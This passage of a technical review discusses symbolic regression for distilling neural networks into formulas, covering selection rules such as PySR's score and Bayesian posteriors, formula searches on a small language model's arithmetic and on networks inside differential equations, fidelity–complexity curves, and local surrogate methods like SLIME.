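The first two rules did best on average, but no rule ranked the true formula first for any of the seven functions. The test was deliberately hard because every rival formula had an advantage in fit, but the result is still a good reason to look at more than the top formula. Soltani and colleagues also cite a study by Ramlan and co-workers in which no rule performed reliably on 20 real datasets.

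Occam's window keeps every formula whose posterior probability is within a set factor of the best one's. A factor of 20, for example, keeps every formula within about 3 nats of the best in log posterior. The fewer formulas it keeps, the more clearly the data single out the best one. Roy and colleagues use a variant that keeps a fixed number of top formulas. The list is always manageable, but readers have to look at the scores to see how clearly the best formula stands out.

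With many queries, the window can leave only one formula on the list, excluding others whose outputs a reader could hardly tell from the best-scoring formula's. If the program fits σ² separately for each formula and two formulas have the same prior probability, a 3-nat lead requires a difference of about 6% in mean squared gap at 100 queries but only 0.06% at 10,000.

Gao and colleagues use a rule that avoids this. They measure each candidate's error on data kept only for this purpose, and treat all candidates as tied if their error is within 10% of the lowest or below a stated tolerance. They then choose the shortest of the tied formulas. More queries make the error estimates more precise without weakening the preference for short formulas. The rule suits a noiseless network well, but it gives no probabilities, and the analyst still has to choose the tolerance.

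### The PySR score

PySR, the genetic search program that Tan and colleagues use, gives each formula on the Pareto front the score

score = ln(previous loss / this loss) / (nodes added)

where "previous" means the next simpler formula on the front, and the loss is by default the mean squared gap. A high score marks a point where a few extra nodes bought a large improvement.

According to PySR's *API Reference*, the program can choose the formula with the highest score, but its default rule, "best", first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest. The table compares three made-up formulas. Its last two columns give their log posteriors relative to the short formula, using a prior that lowers log probability by 2 nats per node and a separately fitted σ².

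| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared gap | Score | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0.040 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 9.9 | 65.3 |
| Long | 9 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 7.0 | 82.9 |

The medium formula has the highest score, but the default rule chooses the long one because the medium formula's loss is just above 0.009, which is 1.5 times the long formula's loss of 0.006. If the long formula's loss had been 0.007, the default rule would have chosen the medium formula. The posterior is highest for the medium formula at 20 queries and for the long one at 100, with the switch near 31.

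Both methods use the drop in log loss per added node. The posterior favours a longer formula when this drop exceeds a threshold of about 2/N per nat of prior penalty, where N is the number of queries. That comes to 0.2 per node at 20 queries and 0.04 at 100. The score has no threshold. It selects the step with the largest drop per added node, regardless of N, so it doesn't favour ever longer formulas as N grows.

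The score has its own weakness: it depends on a formula's neighbours. If the search also finds a four-node formula with a loss of 0.011, the medium formula's score falls from 0.69 to 0.10, the lowest on the front, even though the formula itself hasn't changed. By contrast, the ratio of two formulas' posterior probabilities doesn't depend on what else the search finds.

The simplest formula on the front has no simpler neighbour, so selecting by score can never choose it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo demonstrated the consequence with data generated from a constant, 31, plus noise. Across 12 combinations of noise level and sample size, PySR's default settings always produced a needlessly complex formula, while their own Bayesian program always found the constant. When the data came from a straight line, PySR found the line at low noise but overfitted badly at high noise. A noiseless network that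 outputs a constant wouldn't cause this problem, because the constant would fit exactly and a longer formula couldn't fit better.

### A language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues applied this kind of selection to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They asked it to add and multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in six-digit binary strings. The model always chose its most probable next token, so its answers were not random. A program extracted the final number from each reply. PySR then searched for formulas built from addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials.

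The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR never chose it. For multiplication, the chosen formula works out to

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀))

Tan and colleagues conclude that the model gets these tasks "mostly correct with the addition of some systematic errors". At least some of the recorded products must have been wrong, because if all had been right, x₀x₁ would have had a loss of zero and no formula longer than x₀x₁ could have been on the front.

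However, the extra term doesn't look much like a systematic error. The sine treats x₀ as an angle in radians, so its value jumps from one whole number to the next, with no relation to decimal digits. For a typical three-digit x₀, the term changes the product by about 0.01%. It becomes large only when 31.3 sin(x₀) almost equals 1.66. With the printed constants, the term changes the product by a third or more for four of the 900 three-digit numbers (132, 223, 842 and 933), and by about 1% or less for the others. A search could easily produce such a term if its data included one of these four numbers with a badly wrong answer.

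One wrong answer from the model can make PySR's default rule discard x₀x₁, because the loss squares the errors. Suppose the model gets 999 of 1,000 products right and misses the last by 300,000. The mean squared error of x₀x₁ is then 90 million. A formula that halves the error on that product and barely changes the others has about a quarter of the loss, so the rule would discard x₀x₁ before comparing any scores.

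A Bayesian search with the usual Gaussian likelihood would make the same mistake. With σ² fitted, cutting the loss to a quarter raises the log-likelihood by 693 nats at N = 1,000, far more than any reasonable prior would subtract for eight extra nodes. A likelihood that allows for occasional wild answers fixes this. If it gives each answer a 1% chance of being any number up to a million, a single wild answer lowers the log-likelihood by about 18 nats, however wrong it is. The longer formula's eight extra nodes, at 2 nats each, and two constants, at about 3.5 nats each, lower its log-prior by 23 nats, so x₀x₁ would have the higher posterior.

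Testing both formulas against the model's answers on pairs of numbers that the search never used would help to separate the two readings. The long formula should still beat x₀x₁ if it describes a real regularity in the model's errors, but not if it fitted irregular ones. Tan and colleagues don't report this check for the arithmetic formulas. A more targeted test would hold x₀ at 132 and vary x₁, because the long formula implies that the model gets nearly all of these products badly wrong, by an amount proportional to x₁.

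Even if the long formula failed, the model's errors could be systematic in a way this search can't express. For instance, a language model might go wrong when a calculation involves several carries, and none of the available operators isolates digits. Sorting the wrong answers by number of carries would test that idea better than another formula search. The extraction program could also have introduced errors by picking the wrong number from a reply that included working.

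The counting task has only 64 possible inputs, the strings of six binary digits, so every one can be checked. The chosen formula uses only the first four digits, which implies that changing the last two never changes the model's answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that the task's difficulty might be related to known limits on what transformers can count, but those limits concern strings of arbitrary length and don't explain a failure on six digits.

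### What the spread of the posterior means

A network's outputs have no noise, so the spread of the posterior can't represent uncertainty about them. If the sampled formulas give values between 0.24 and 0.34 at some input, the network still has only one output there, which anyone can find by running it.

The spread of the posterior measures doubt about which formula fits best, given the allowed formulas, the prior, the assumed tolerance and the queries. Reuter and de Franca call this doubt approximation uncertainty. More queries usually reduce it without reducing the gap between formula and network, so a narrow posterior doesn't imply a close fit.

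Guimerà and Sales-Pardo distinguish two situations in which many formulas score almost as well as the best. In the first, the formulas are all similar to the one that generated the data, so the choice hardly matters and one formula can represent the rest. In the second, which they say is the norm in real datasets, the formulas explain the same data in conflicting ways. Such a collection is called a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses contradict each other about a crime. For a Rashomon set, it is more useful to report what most of the formulas have in common, such as whether the output rises with x₁, than a single formula.

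Disagreement between formulas also shows which input to query next. In the dial example, √(x²) and min(√(x²), 1) give different outputs at x = 2, so querying the network there helps choose between them. Such a measurement may be expensive or impossible in a laboratory, but querying a network takes a fraction of a second.

Conformal prediction gives better error bars for the chosen formula than the posterior does. Reuter and de Franca describe the method for ordinary data, and it is easy to apply to a network. The analyst draws, say, 247 new inputs at random from the query distribution, measures the absolute gap between formula and network at each, and sorts the gaps. The 236th smallest is the error bar. The gap at another input drawn from the same distribution will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 95%.

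This guarantee requires only that the new input be drawn in the same way as the 247, which an analyst who controls the queries can arrange. It holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian and the formula is incorrect. The 95% is an average over inputs, however, so the exceptions could all fall in one region where the formula fails badly.

### Averaging instead of choosing

An analyst can evaluate every sampled formula at an input and average the results instead of choosing one formula. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend this for prediction, because even the most plausible formula usually has a low posterior probability. Boussif and colleagues found that such an average predicted better than a competing sampler in their noisiest test.

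At any input, the squared error of the formulas' average output equals their average squared error minus the variance of their outputs. If two formulas miss the network's output by +0.10 and −0.06, their average misses by only +0.02. If they miss by +0.10 and +0.06, their average misses by +0.08, which is worse than the second formula alone. Averaging therefore helps most when the formulas err in different directions. Short formulas for the same network may well err in the same direction, because they all leave out the same small features.

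Averaging the sampled formulas is poorly suited to symbolic distillation. The average of 200 ten-node formulas is itself a formula with more than 2,000 nodes, which is no easier to read than a small network. It is also of little use for predicting the network's outputs, because running the network gives them exactly.

An average can also hide a disagreement that the reader should know about. At x = 2, √(x²) gives the network's output of 2 and min(√(x²), 1) gives the dial's reading of 1, but their equal-weight average is 1.5.

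## The method applied to networks inside differential equations

In his draft study of March 2026, Strouwen applies the whole procedure to trained networks that stand in for unknown terms in differential equations. He wants formulas that express a scientific law, and uses the network only as a means of finding them.

### A network in place of an unknown term

A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes. From the rates and a starting point, a computer can work out what happens next, one small step at a time. Scientists often know only some of the terms in such an equation. In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2021) keep the known terms and replace the unknown ones with a flexible function, such as a neural network. They call the result a universal differential equation.

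Strouwen's first example is the Lotka–Volterra model of prey x₁ and predators x₂:

dx₁/dt = 1.3x₁ − 0.9x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −1.8x₂ + 0.8x₁x₂

Without the other species, the prey multiply and the predators die out. The terms with x₁x₂ represent encounters, in which predators eat prey and produce more predators. Strouwen takes noisy measurements of this system and keeps the growth and death terms, 1.3x₁ and −1.8x₂. He treats the two encounter terms as unknown and replaces them with network outputs φ₁ and φ₂.

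Nobody measures φ₁ or φ₂ directly. During training, a program solves the equations with the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the computed and measured populations. This requires calculating how the error depends on each weight through that weight's effect on the whole simulated history. Much of the software that Rackauckas and colleagues describe exists to make this calculation fast and stable.

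Rackauckas and colleagues used the same model to show why training a network first can help. They assumed many measurements of the prey but few of the predators. SINDy, a method that picks a few terms from a fixed list, recovered the correct equations when they ran it on the trained network's outputs, but failed when they ran it directly on the measurements. SINDy needs rates of change, and without the network it has to estimate them from the differences between successive measurements. The trained network gives a value for the unknown term at any moment.

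What the network learns depends on which terms the scientist fixes. In the version by Rackauckas and colleagues, the predators' death rate is also unknown, and training fits it along with the weights. Training could then produce a death rate of 1.0 instead of 1.8, with the network computing 0.8x₂(x₁ − 1). The simulated populations would be identical, but the search would return a different formula. Strouwen avoids this by fixing the birth and death rates at their true values.

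A second ambiguity remains. In the true model, the populations from a single run trace a closed loop, along which the quantity

0.8x₁ − 1.8 ln x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 1.3 ln x₂

keeps the same value, say c. Adding any multiple of this quantity minus c to −0.9x₁x₂ changes nothing on the loop. Measurements from one run therefore can't tell these functions apart, and neither can queries at the measurement times. Away from the loop, the network's outputs depend on its design and starting weights, and the prior alone decides between formulas that agree on the loop.

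### Twenty formulas for predators and prey

For each network output, Strouwen runs 100 separate chains of 100,000 steps and keeps only the last formula from each, so ten million proposals yield 100 formulas. These formulas are independent of one another, unlike successive formulas in a single chain. But the last formulas alone don't show whether the chains have converged. If he had also saved the formulas at step 50,000, he could have checked whether the distribution of formulas was still changing.

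The moves follow those of Jin and colleagues, with better treatment of constants. When a tree gains or loses an lt node, the other constants stay as they were, though a new lt node still starts with random constants. After every 1,000 tree proposals, the program runs ten steps of NUTS, a sampler that uses gradients to move the constants and σ towards probable values. It runs another 100 steps at the end.

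Strouwen prints ten sampled formulas for each term. The table shows them after simplification.

| Term | Sampled formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ (true: −0.9x₁x₂) | −x₁x₂ | 8 |
| | −0.89x₁x₂ − 0.20 | 1 |
| | 1.50 − 1.16x₁ − 1.25x₂ | 1 |
| φ₂ (true: 0.8x₁x₂) | x₁x₂ | 6 |
| | 0.79x₁x₂ + 0.26 | 1 |
| | 0.91x₁x₂ − 0.13x₁ | 1 |
| | x₁x₂ − 1/x₁ | 1 |
| | 0.37x₁x₂² + 0.80 | 1 |

The product x₁x₂ appears in 18 of the 20 formulas, so the search clearly found the main structure. The proportions are much less certain, because a formula with a posterior probability of 10% would be missing from ten samples about 35% of the time. Strouwen doesn't explain how he got from 100 chains to the ten formulas in each list.

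The one formula for φ₁ with no product is close to the true term at smaller populations but not at larger ones. At one prey and one predator it gives −0.91, and the true term is −0.90. At 2.25 prey and 1.44 predators, where the true populations are in balance, it gives −2.92, and the true term is −2.93. But at four prey and three predators it gives −6.9, while the true term is −10.8. If the queries include few points with large numbers of both animals, the search can therefore keep a linear formula even though the true term is a product.

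A population of zero should stay at zero. All 14 plain products have this property because x₁x₂ is zero when either population is, but the other six formulas lack it. With 0.79x₁x₂ + 0.26, predators appear at a steady rate where there were none, and with −0.89x₁x₂ − 0.20, an extinct prey population becomes negative. Both formulas recover the coefficient almost exactly, but the lt node that supplies it also adds an intercept that the true law doesn't have.

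This setup doesn't force the network's own output to be zero when the corresponding population is zero either, so the plain products may well describe the ecology better than the network does. Writing the unknown terms as x₁ψ₁ and x₂ψ₂, with the network supplying only ψ₁ and ψ₂, would guarantee this property. Any formula for ψ₁ that stays finite would then keep an extinct prey population extinct.

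### What the missing coefficients change

Strouwen describes the most common result as slightly too parsimonious. The plain products overstate the interaction strength by 11% for φ₁ (1 instead of 0.9) and by 25% for φ₂ (1 instead of 0.8).

These errors carry over to the predicted populations. In the true model, the predator population is steady when 0.8x₁ = 1.8, or at 2.25 prey, and the prey population is steady when 0.9x₂ = 1.3, or at 1.44 predators. With the plain products, the balance point moves to 1.8 prey and 1.3 predators. In this model the balance point is also the average over a full cycle, so the formulas would underestimate the average number of prey by 20% and of predators by 10%.

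However, the size of the error depends on the units. If Strouwen had counted prey in units 1.25 times as large and predators in units 1.11 times as large, both true coefficients would have been 1, and the plain products would have been correct.

The prior's penalty for an lt node, worked out earlier, is enough to explain why most samples leave the coefficient out. Alternatively, the network may have learned coefficients other than 0.9 and 0.8 from the noisy measurements. Fitting a single multiple of x₁x₂ to the network's outputs would show which coefficients it had learned, but Strouwen doesn't report such a fit.

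### Two experiments on a bioreactor

The second example is a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank in which microbes grow on a nutrient that an operator pumps in over time. The equations track the nutrient concentration C, the concentration of microbes and the volume of liquid. The feed has a nutrient concentration of 50, and each unit of nutrient consumed produces 0.777 units of microbes. The unknown term is the growth rate μ, which depends only on C. The true law is the Monod equation:

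μ = μ_max C/(K + C)

Growth rises almost in proportion to C when nutrient is scarce and levels off at μ_max when it is plentiful. K is the concentration at which growth reaches half of μ_max.

A small network is enough for this. SciML's *Optimal Data Gathering for Missing Physics*, a software tutorial on the same kind of reactor, uses two hidden layers of five neurons each, or 46 adjustable numbers if every neuron has a bias. Strouwen's network may differ. Anyone can see what the network does by plotting it, since it has one input and one output. The formula is useful for showing whether the curve follows a law that a biologist would recognise, and it replaces 46 numbers with two.

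The operator controls the feed rate, and some feeding schedules produce more informative data than others. Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu had earlier developed a way to design the schedule in rounds. They train the network, run a formula search, and choose the next experiment to distinguish between the candidate formulas, then retrain the network on the new data and search again. A genetic search found the Monod equation using data from the designed experiment, but not using data from an experiment with a random feeding schedule.

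This resembles querying a network at the inputs where candidate formulas disagree, except that new measurements can also correct the network's mistakes.

Strouwen then applied the Bayesian search to the data from both experiments and published ten formulas for each. He reports that the designed experiment gave almost entirely rational functions (ratios of polynomials), like the Monod equation. Their curves lie close to the true one. The random experiment gave a wide range of unfamiliar functions, and none had the Monod shape. Here are six of the 20 formulas, simplified, with the growth rates they imply at three concentrations.

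| Experiment | Formula | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | C/(2C + 15.15) | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.420 |
| Designed | C/(2C + 20.09) | 0.045 | 0.249 | 0.400 |
| Designed | C/(2.35C + 18.88) | 0.047 | 0.236 | 0.354 |
| Designed | exp(−exp(2/(C + 1))) | 0.066 | 0.301 | 0.350 |
| Random | exp(−1 − 1/C) | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Random | 0.37 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The top three formulas are exact Monod equations. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first by 2 gives 0.5C/(C + 7.58), so μ_max is 0.5 and K is 7.58. The second has the same μ_max but a K of 10.04. Strouwen doesn't give the true values, so a reader can't tell from the paper which formula is closer.

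The fourth formula isn't rational, and at least two others in the designed experiment's list also keep an exponential of C, so "almost all" is a slight overstatement. The double exponential's values at 1 and 10 are close to those of the first formula, so the data may do little to distinguish between forms. A biologist would find the double exponential far harder to interpret.

The last formula in the table makes growth independent of nutrient. It is a strange law, but it could be a fair summary of a network trained only on plentiful nutrient, where the Monod curve is nearly flat. At C = 40, both formulas from the random experiment are within the range of the designed ones. At C = 10, exp(−1 − 1/C) is just above that range, and at C = 1 both formulas are two to eight times too high. This could be because the nutrient rarely ran low under the random schedule, though that explanation may not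 cover the other, more complicated formulas on that list.

### Constants made from C/C

The formulas in the table are simplified from the ones Strouwen prints. His version of the first is C/((C + C) + exp(exp(C/C))). Since C/C is always 1, the double exponential is about 15.15.

The C/C helps the formula get around the prior's penalty on large intercepts. An intercept b of 15.15 in an lt node would lie about 15 standard deviations from the centre of its prior, which would lower the log prior by about 115 nats compared with an intercept of zero. Building the same number from exp(exp(C/C)) lowers it by only about 10 nats. Another formula from the designed experiment uses three nested lt nodes and ends up with a constant of about 14.45 in the same position.

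Rescaling the input would remove the problem. With concentration measured in units of 15, the first formula becomes almost exactly C/(2C + 1), which needs no large constant. Computer algebra would also simplify the printed formulas, but only after the sampler had used its steps to build them.

Strouwen's selection method may also have made the formulas longer. For the bioreactor, he prints the ten formulas with the highest likelihood rather than ten draws from the posterior, so the prior's penalty on length does not affect the ranking.

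Plotting only the ten best-fitting formulas out of 100 also weakens Strouwen's comparison of the two experiments, from which he concludes that the designed one greatly reduced the uncertainty about the model's structure. Those ten are likely to resemble one another more than the full 100 do, so their curves can form a tight band even when the posterior is broad. Plotting all 100 for each experiment would be fairer, and repeating the random experiment with several schedules would help show whether the one he used was unlucky. The designed experiment was probably more informative, since the difference he reports is large and agrees with the earlier result from genetic search, but how much it narrowed the posterior is still unknown.

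### Agreement with the network

Strouwen gives no number for how closely any formula matches the network. One figure plots the bioreactor network's outputs alongside the formulas and the true law, but he describes the formulas by how close they come to the true law, which is reasonable for his purpose.

The poor curves from the random experiment could have several causes. The network may have learned the wrong growth rate, and the formulas may have matched it closely. Or the network may have learned the right values where it had data, and the formulas may match it there but be wrong elsewhere. The chains may also not have converged, and the formulas may fit the network badly. The mean squared gap between the formulas and the network at the queried points would identify bad fits, and comparing the network with the Monod curve would help separate the first two explanations.

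The sampled values of σ would also be informative, but the prior on σ affects them, so they would need careful interpretation. Even if a formula matched the network exactly at, say, 15 measurement times, the most probable σ would be 1/17, or about 0.06. For comparison, the growth rates in the table run from about 0.05 to 0.42. With σ at 0.06, a formula that missed the network by 0.02 at all 15 times would have a log-likelihood less than one nat below that of a perfect formula.

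Strouwen uses the same prior on σ for the predator–prey terms, which have a magnitude of about 3 when the populations are in balance. A σ of 0.06 is about 2% of such a term but 15% of the highest growth rate in the table. Scaling the prior to the spread of the network's outputs would give both searches a comparable tolerance.

### Searching without the network

Strouwen originally planned to do without the network by putting each candidate tree into the differential equations, solving them, and comparing the solution with the measurements. This proved computationally infeasible because every candidate would need its own run of the solver, and the software he uses to evaluate trees isn't optimised for that. He adds that random walks of this kind become inefficient when there are many quantities to sample. Once a network has been trained, trees can be scored without running the solver.

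The shortcut leaves out some uncertainty because its posterior treats the outputs of one trained network as the data, although those outputs depend on measurement noise and the random starting weights. Another training run could produce different outputs and different formulas. Setting σ from the spread between several copies of a network, as Makinen and colleagues do, would include part of this variation.

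Strouwen also has to sample φ₁ and φ₂ separately, even though both terms describe the same encounters. If someone paired the printed samples at random, 48% of the pairs would consist of two plain products, and some would combine a product for one animal with a very different form for the other. A direct search could score each pair by the populations it predicts. It could also estimate unknown rates, such as the predators' death rate, along with the formulas. Strouwen hopes this would lead to experiments designed to tell formulas apart and to measure their constants precisely.

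*Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) reports a Bayesian search that works directly on time series, with no network in between. It found the true equations from only tens of data points, even at fairly high noise. For bacterial growth, it found models that performed significantly better than the logistic and Gompertz curves biologists typically use. The obstacle Strouwen met may therefore come more from his software and sampler than from the direct approach.

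Removing the network helps a scientist studying microbes because it removes a source of error, but it leaves someone who wants to understand a trained network without the thing they are studying. Makinen and colleagues also keep the network, but unlike Strouwen, they don't sample formulas from a posterior.

With modest changes, Strouwen's setup could test distillation. He could query the bioreactor network across the whole range of concentrations instead of only at the measurement times, rescale its input and output, and report each formula's error relative to the network and to the Monod curve separately. Because the network has a single input, a few hundred queries would capture almost all of its behaviour in that range.

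## How much accuracy a short formula gives up

Measuring how closely a formula follows the bioreactor network would be easy, but the result would depend on how long the formula may be. Once an analyst has fixed the operators, the inputs and the measure of error, formulas of a given size have a smallest error they can reach:

E(k) = smallest error of any formula with at most k nodes

Plotted against k, this gives the fidelity–complexity curve. It never rises, because a higher limit still admits all the shorter formulas.

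Suppose a network computes 0.8x₁x₂, its inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and formulas can combine inputs and constants only by addition and multiplication. The best one-node formula is the constant 0, with a mean squared gap of 0.64. The three-node formula x₁x₂ reduces the gap to 0.04, which leaves about 6% of the output variance unexplained. The exact formula needs five nodes.

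### Steep curves and flat ones

The error in approximating a smooth function of one or two inputs usually falls steeply as the formula gets longer. For example, between −1 and 1, the best straight line stays within 0.28 of eˣ, the best quadratic within 0.045 and the best cubic within 0.0055. Each extra power adds four nodes to the formula and cuts the worst error by a factor of six to eight.

Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature readings and the equation for heat flow, then distilled the network into sin(3.144x)e^(−1.981t). This formula has nine nodes and stays within 0.003 of the exact solution over the whole range.

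Composition also helps, because a formula can build an intermediate quantity once and then transform it. With square and cube operators, ((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)²)³ has nine nodes, whereas its expanded form has 84 terms.

When a network's output has sharp corners, accuracy improves slowly as the formula gets longer. Polynomials approximate |x| badly. On [−1, 1], the best quadratic is off by up to 0.125, and reducing the maximum error to 0.0055 takes a polynomial of about degree 50. Adding max to the operator list solves this, since max(x, −x) equals |x| exactly and has only four nodes. But a network can have many corners at unrelated places, and each needs its own term, such as 0.7 max(x − 0.3, 0), which takes about eight nodes including the plus sign that joins it to the rest. A formula with twenty corners therefore needs about 160 nodes, which makes it hardly simpler than the network.

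A short formula also loses accuracy when the network depends on many inputs. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of 100 independent inputs on the same scale, with unequal weights of similar size. A formula with ten of the terms has 39 nodes and accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. The exact formula has 399 nodes.

Behmer, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator*, measured both kinds of curve on one model, a fast statistical approximation to simulations of the gas between galaxies. The model is a Gaussian process rather than a neural network, but an analyst can query it in the same way. When they varied only the parameter that sets how much light the gas absorbs, the loss fell from 31.7 with one node to 0.0024 with twenty. When they searched for a single formula in six parameters, formulas of up to 25 nodes reproduced the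 outputs but responded to only a few independent combinations of the parameters. With a limit of 100 nodes, the formulas responded to about five of the six independent combinations.

The loss can also stay nearly flat as a formula grows, then drop. For a network component trained on simulated particles, Tan and colleagues found that the first ten nodes reduced the loss by only 5%, from 0.0888 to 0.0843, while eight more reduced it to 0.0128. The target is roughly a product of several factors, and a formula with only some of them fits little better than a constant. Anyone who stopped at ten nodes would have wrongly concluded that no short formula fits.

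### Which measurements carry over to a Bayesian search

Most published measurements of fidelity come from genetic search, usually with PySR or the Julia package it is built on. Some of them are still informative about Bayesian search. If a genetic search finds a twenty-node formula with an error of 0.01, then E(20) is at most 0.01, regardless of the search method. A Bayesian program with the same operators could also score that formula.

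A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the program may have missed a good formula. *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (2026) separates the two possibilities for formulas that describe physical laws, and the same inequality holds for a target network:

error of the formula found ≤ error of the best allowed formula + distance between the two formulas

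Only the first term on the right is a property of the allowed formulas. The second depends on the search, so a better sampler could reduce it. Running times and differences between repeated runs are also properties of the search. The choice of one formula from the Pareto front is too, since a posterior might give more weight to a different point on the same curve.

### Replacing layers of a language model

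Tan and colleagues tested formulas inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, in the May 2026 revision of their SymTorch work. The model has 28 layers, each with a feed-forward block that processes one position in the text at a time. Each block takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536.

That is far too many inputs for a formula search, so Tan and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept 32 components of each block's input and 8 of its output, and used PySR to fit one formula to each output component. They tried this on each of the 28 layers separately, ranked the layers by how much damage the replacement did, and then replaced several at once, starting with the least damaging.

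Damage was measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79, so its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. The table shows how much each intervention added to the perplexity.

| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Block skipped |
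|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With four layers replaced, the model processed 9.8% more tokens per second and used 10.7% less memory.

The "compression only" column is a control in which the original block still runs, but its input passes through the 32 components and its output through the 8. For one layer, this lowers accuracy as much as the formulas do. Tan and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from reducing the dimensions. The same would apply to a Bayesian search, since the compression happens before any search begins.

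However, the control doesn't show that the formulas reproduce the compressed block. If they did so exactly, the first two columns would be identical, but with ten layers changed, the formulas add 19.7 points and the compressed blocks add 58.7. The formulas are better for the language model there, but they must behave quite differently from the compressed blocks.

Perplexity also changes little when the replaced block matters little, even if the formulas are inaccurate. Skipping the least important block raises perplexity by only 0.565 points, and using the formulas instead avoids about a fifth of that increase. Even this improvement may not come from the formulas, because converting the 8 PCA components back adds the block's average output, which would happen even if every formula returned zero. This constant output is the first point on the fidelity–complexity curve, but Tan and colleagues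 don't report how much it raises perplexity.

The skipping condition may also be harsher than simply removing the block. Tan and colleagues describe it as replacing the block with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The model adds each block's output to a running total, so if they did this literally, they added a copy of the block's input to that total instead of adding nothing.

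For 26 of the 28 layers, adding the formulas changed the result by less than half a point compared with compression alone. But in the second layer, compression alone worsened the result by 4.8 points, and compression with formulas worsened it by 1,981.7. The formulas could include reciprocals and exponentials, which can produce enormous values on unusual inputs, so a few such values might explain the failure.

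Tan and colleagues also say the versions with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar open models. Their figures support this only up to four layers. With five layers replaced, the modified model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 14.21, but processes 5,302 tokens per second compared with Llama's 6,048. With six or seven, it is both slower and less accurate than Llama.

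The experiment is better evidence about compressing a model than about explaining one. The replacements don't make the blocks easier to understand, because each consists of eight formulas in up to 32 variables, and each variable is a mixture of 1,536 activations.

### Formulas that hold near one input

Even if a network's overall curve is flat, an analyst can look for a short formula that works near one input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs around a chosen point. SLIME replaces the linear model with a formula found by symbolic regression. It fits this formula to the chosen point's nearest neighbours in the real dataset and to artificial points scattered around it.

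Tan and colleagues compared LIME and SLIME on networks trained on eight datasets, at five points each. For the six classification datasets, they measured the KL divergence between the network's predicted probabilities and the surrogate's at each point, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence averaged 0.77 for LIME and 0.03 for SLIME over the 30 points, and SLIME did worse than LIME at only one of them.

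The other two datasets involve predicting a number. For these, the measure is squared error on 500 new points around each chosen point, in units where the predicted quantity has a variance of 1 over the whole dataset. For California house prices, the error averaged 14.5 for LIME and 0.37 for SLIME. For concrete strength, it averaged 1.67 for LIME and 0.07 for SLIME.

Most of that gap probably comes from how LIME was fitted rather than from the limits of linear models. Tan and colleagues also report R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than the local average. LIME's R² was negative at nine of the ten points and as low as −74. A linear model fitted by least squares to these same neighbourhoods would score about 0 or better, because it can always predict a constant. LIME ran with its default settings, which probably fitted it to a much wider region. At the one point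 where LIME's R² was positive, it was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for SLIME. A fairer test would fit both kinds of surrogate to the same points.

SLIME's R² was negative at four of the ten points, so its formulas fit worse there than a constant. A formula can also match the network closely at the chosen point but poorly around it. At one point in a dataset on personal income, SLIME's KL divergence was only 0.04, but its formula matched the network's classification on 32% of the surrounding points, by weight.

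Even a good local formula doesn't show where it stops being accurate. Explaining why the network values two distant houses differently takes two formulas, and there is no rule for getting from one to the other. Comparing several local formulas can help. All five for California contain the reciprocal of x₅, which in the dataset's usual ordering is the average number of people per household. This suggests looking for the same dependence in a global formula.

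### Values, slopes and trajectories

A formula can match a network's outputs closely and still be wrong about how they change with each input. Suppose a network computes 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, with both inputs on the same scale. The formula 10x₁ is off by about 1% of a typical output, but it implies that x₂ has no effect.

Behmer and colleagues repeatedly found that a formula could match the emulator's values closely but not its slope. They fitted a separate formula for each of 11 parameters and compared its slope with the emulator's. For the strength of heating by black holes, the formula's values were off by 0.38% on average, but its slope was typically off by 77%. They sometimes tested slopes with a simpler formula from the same front, but for this parameter neither choice matched the emulator's slope. With a short search, six of the 11 formulas didn't contain the parameter they were fitted for.

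To correct the slopes, they added the squared error in the slope to the loss. With the same limit of 20 nodes, nine of the 11 formulas then had slopes within 25% of the emulator's, up from five. Each search took about three times as long. Allowing longer formulas was less reliable. For the parameter they studied most closely, raising the limit to 35 nodes fixed the slope in only two of five runs, while the new loss fixed it in all five at 20 nodes.

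A Bayesian search could do the same by treating the slopes as extra outputs with their own tolerance. Software can calculate a network's slopes directly, so this needs no new experiments.

Errors in a formula for rates of change can also accumulate or cancel when the rates are integrated over time. Suppose a network gives a constant speed of 1. One formula gives 1.02, and another gives 1 + 0.05 sin(20t). The second has the larger typical error in speed, about 0.035 compared with 0.02. But the first formula's position is off by 0.2 after 10 units of time, while the second's is never off by more than 0.005.

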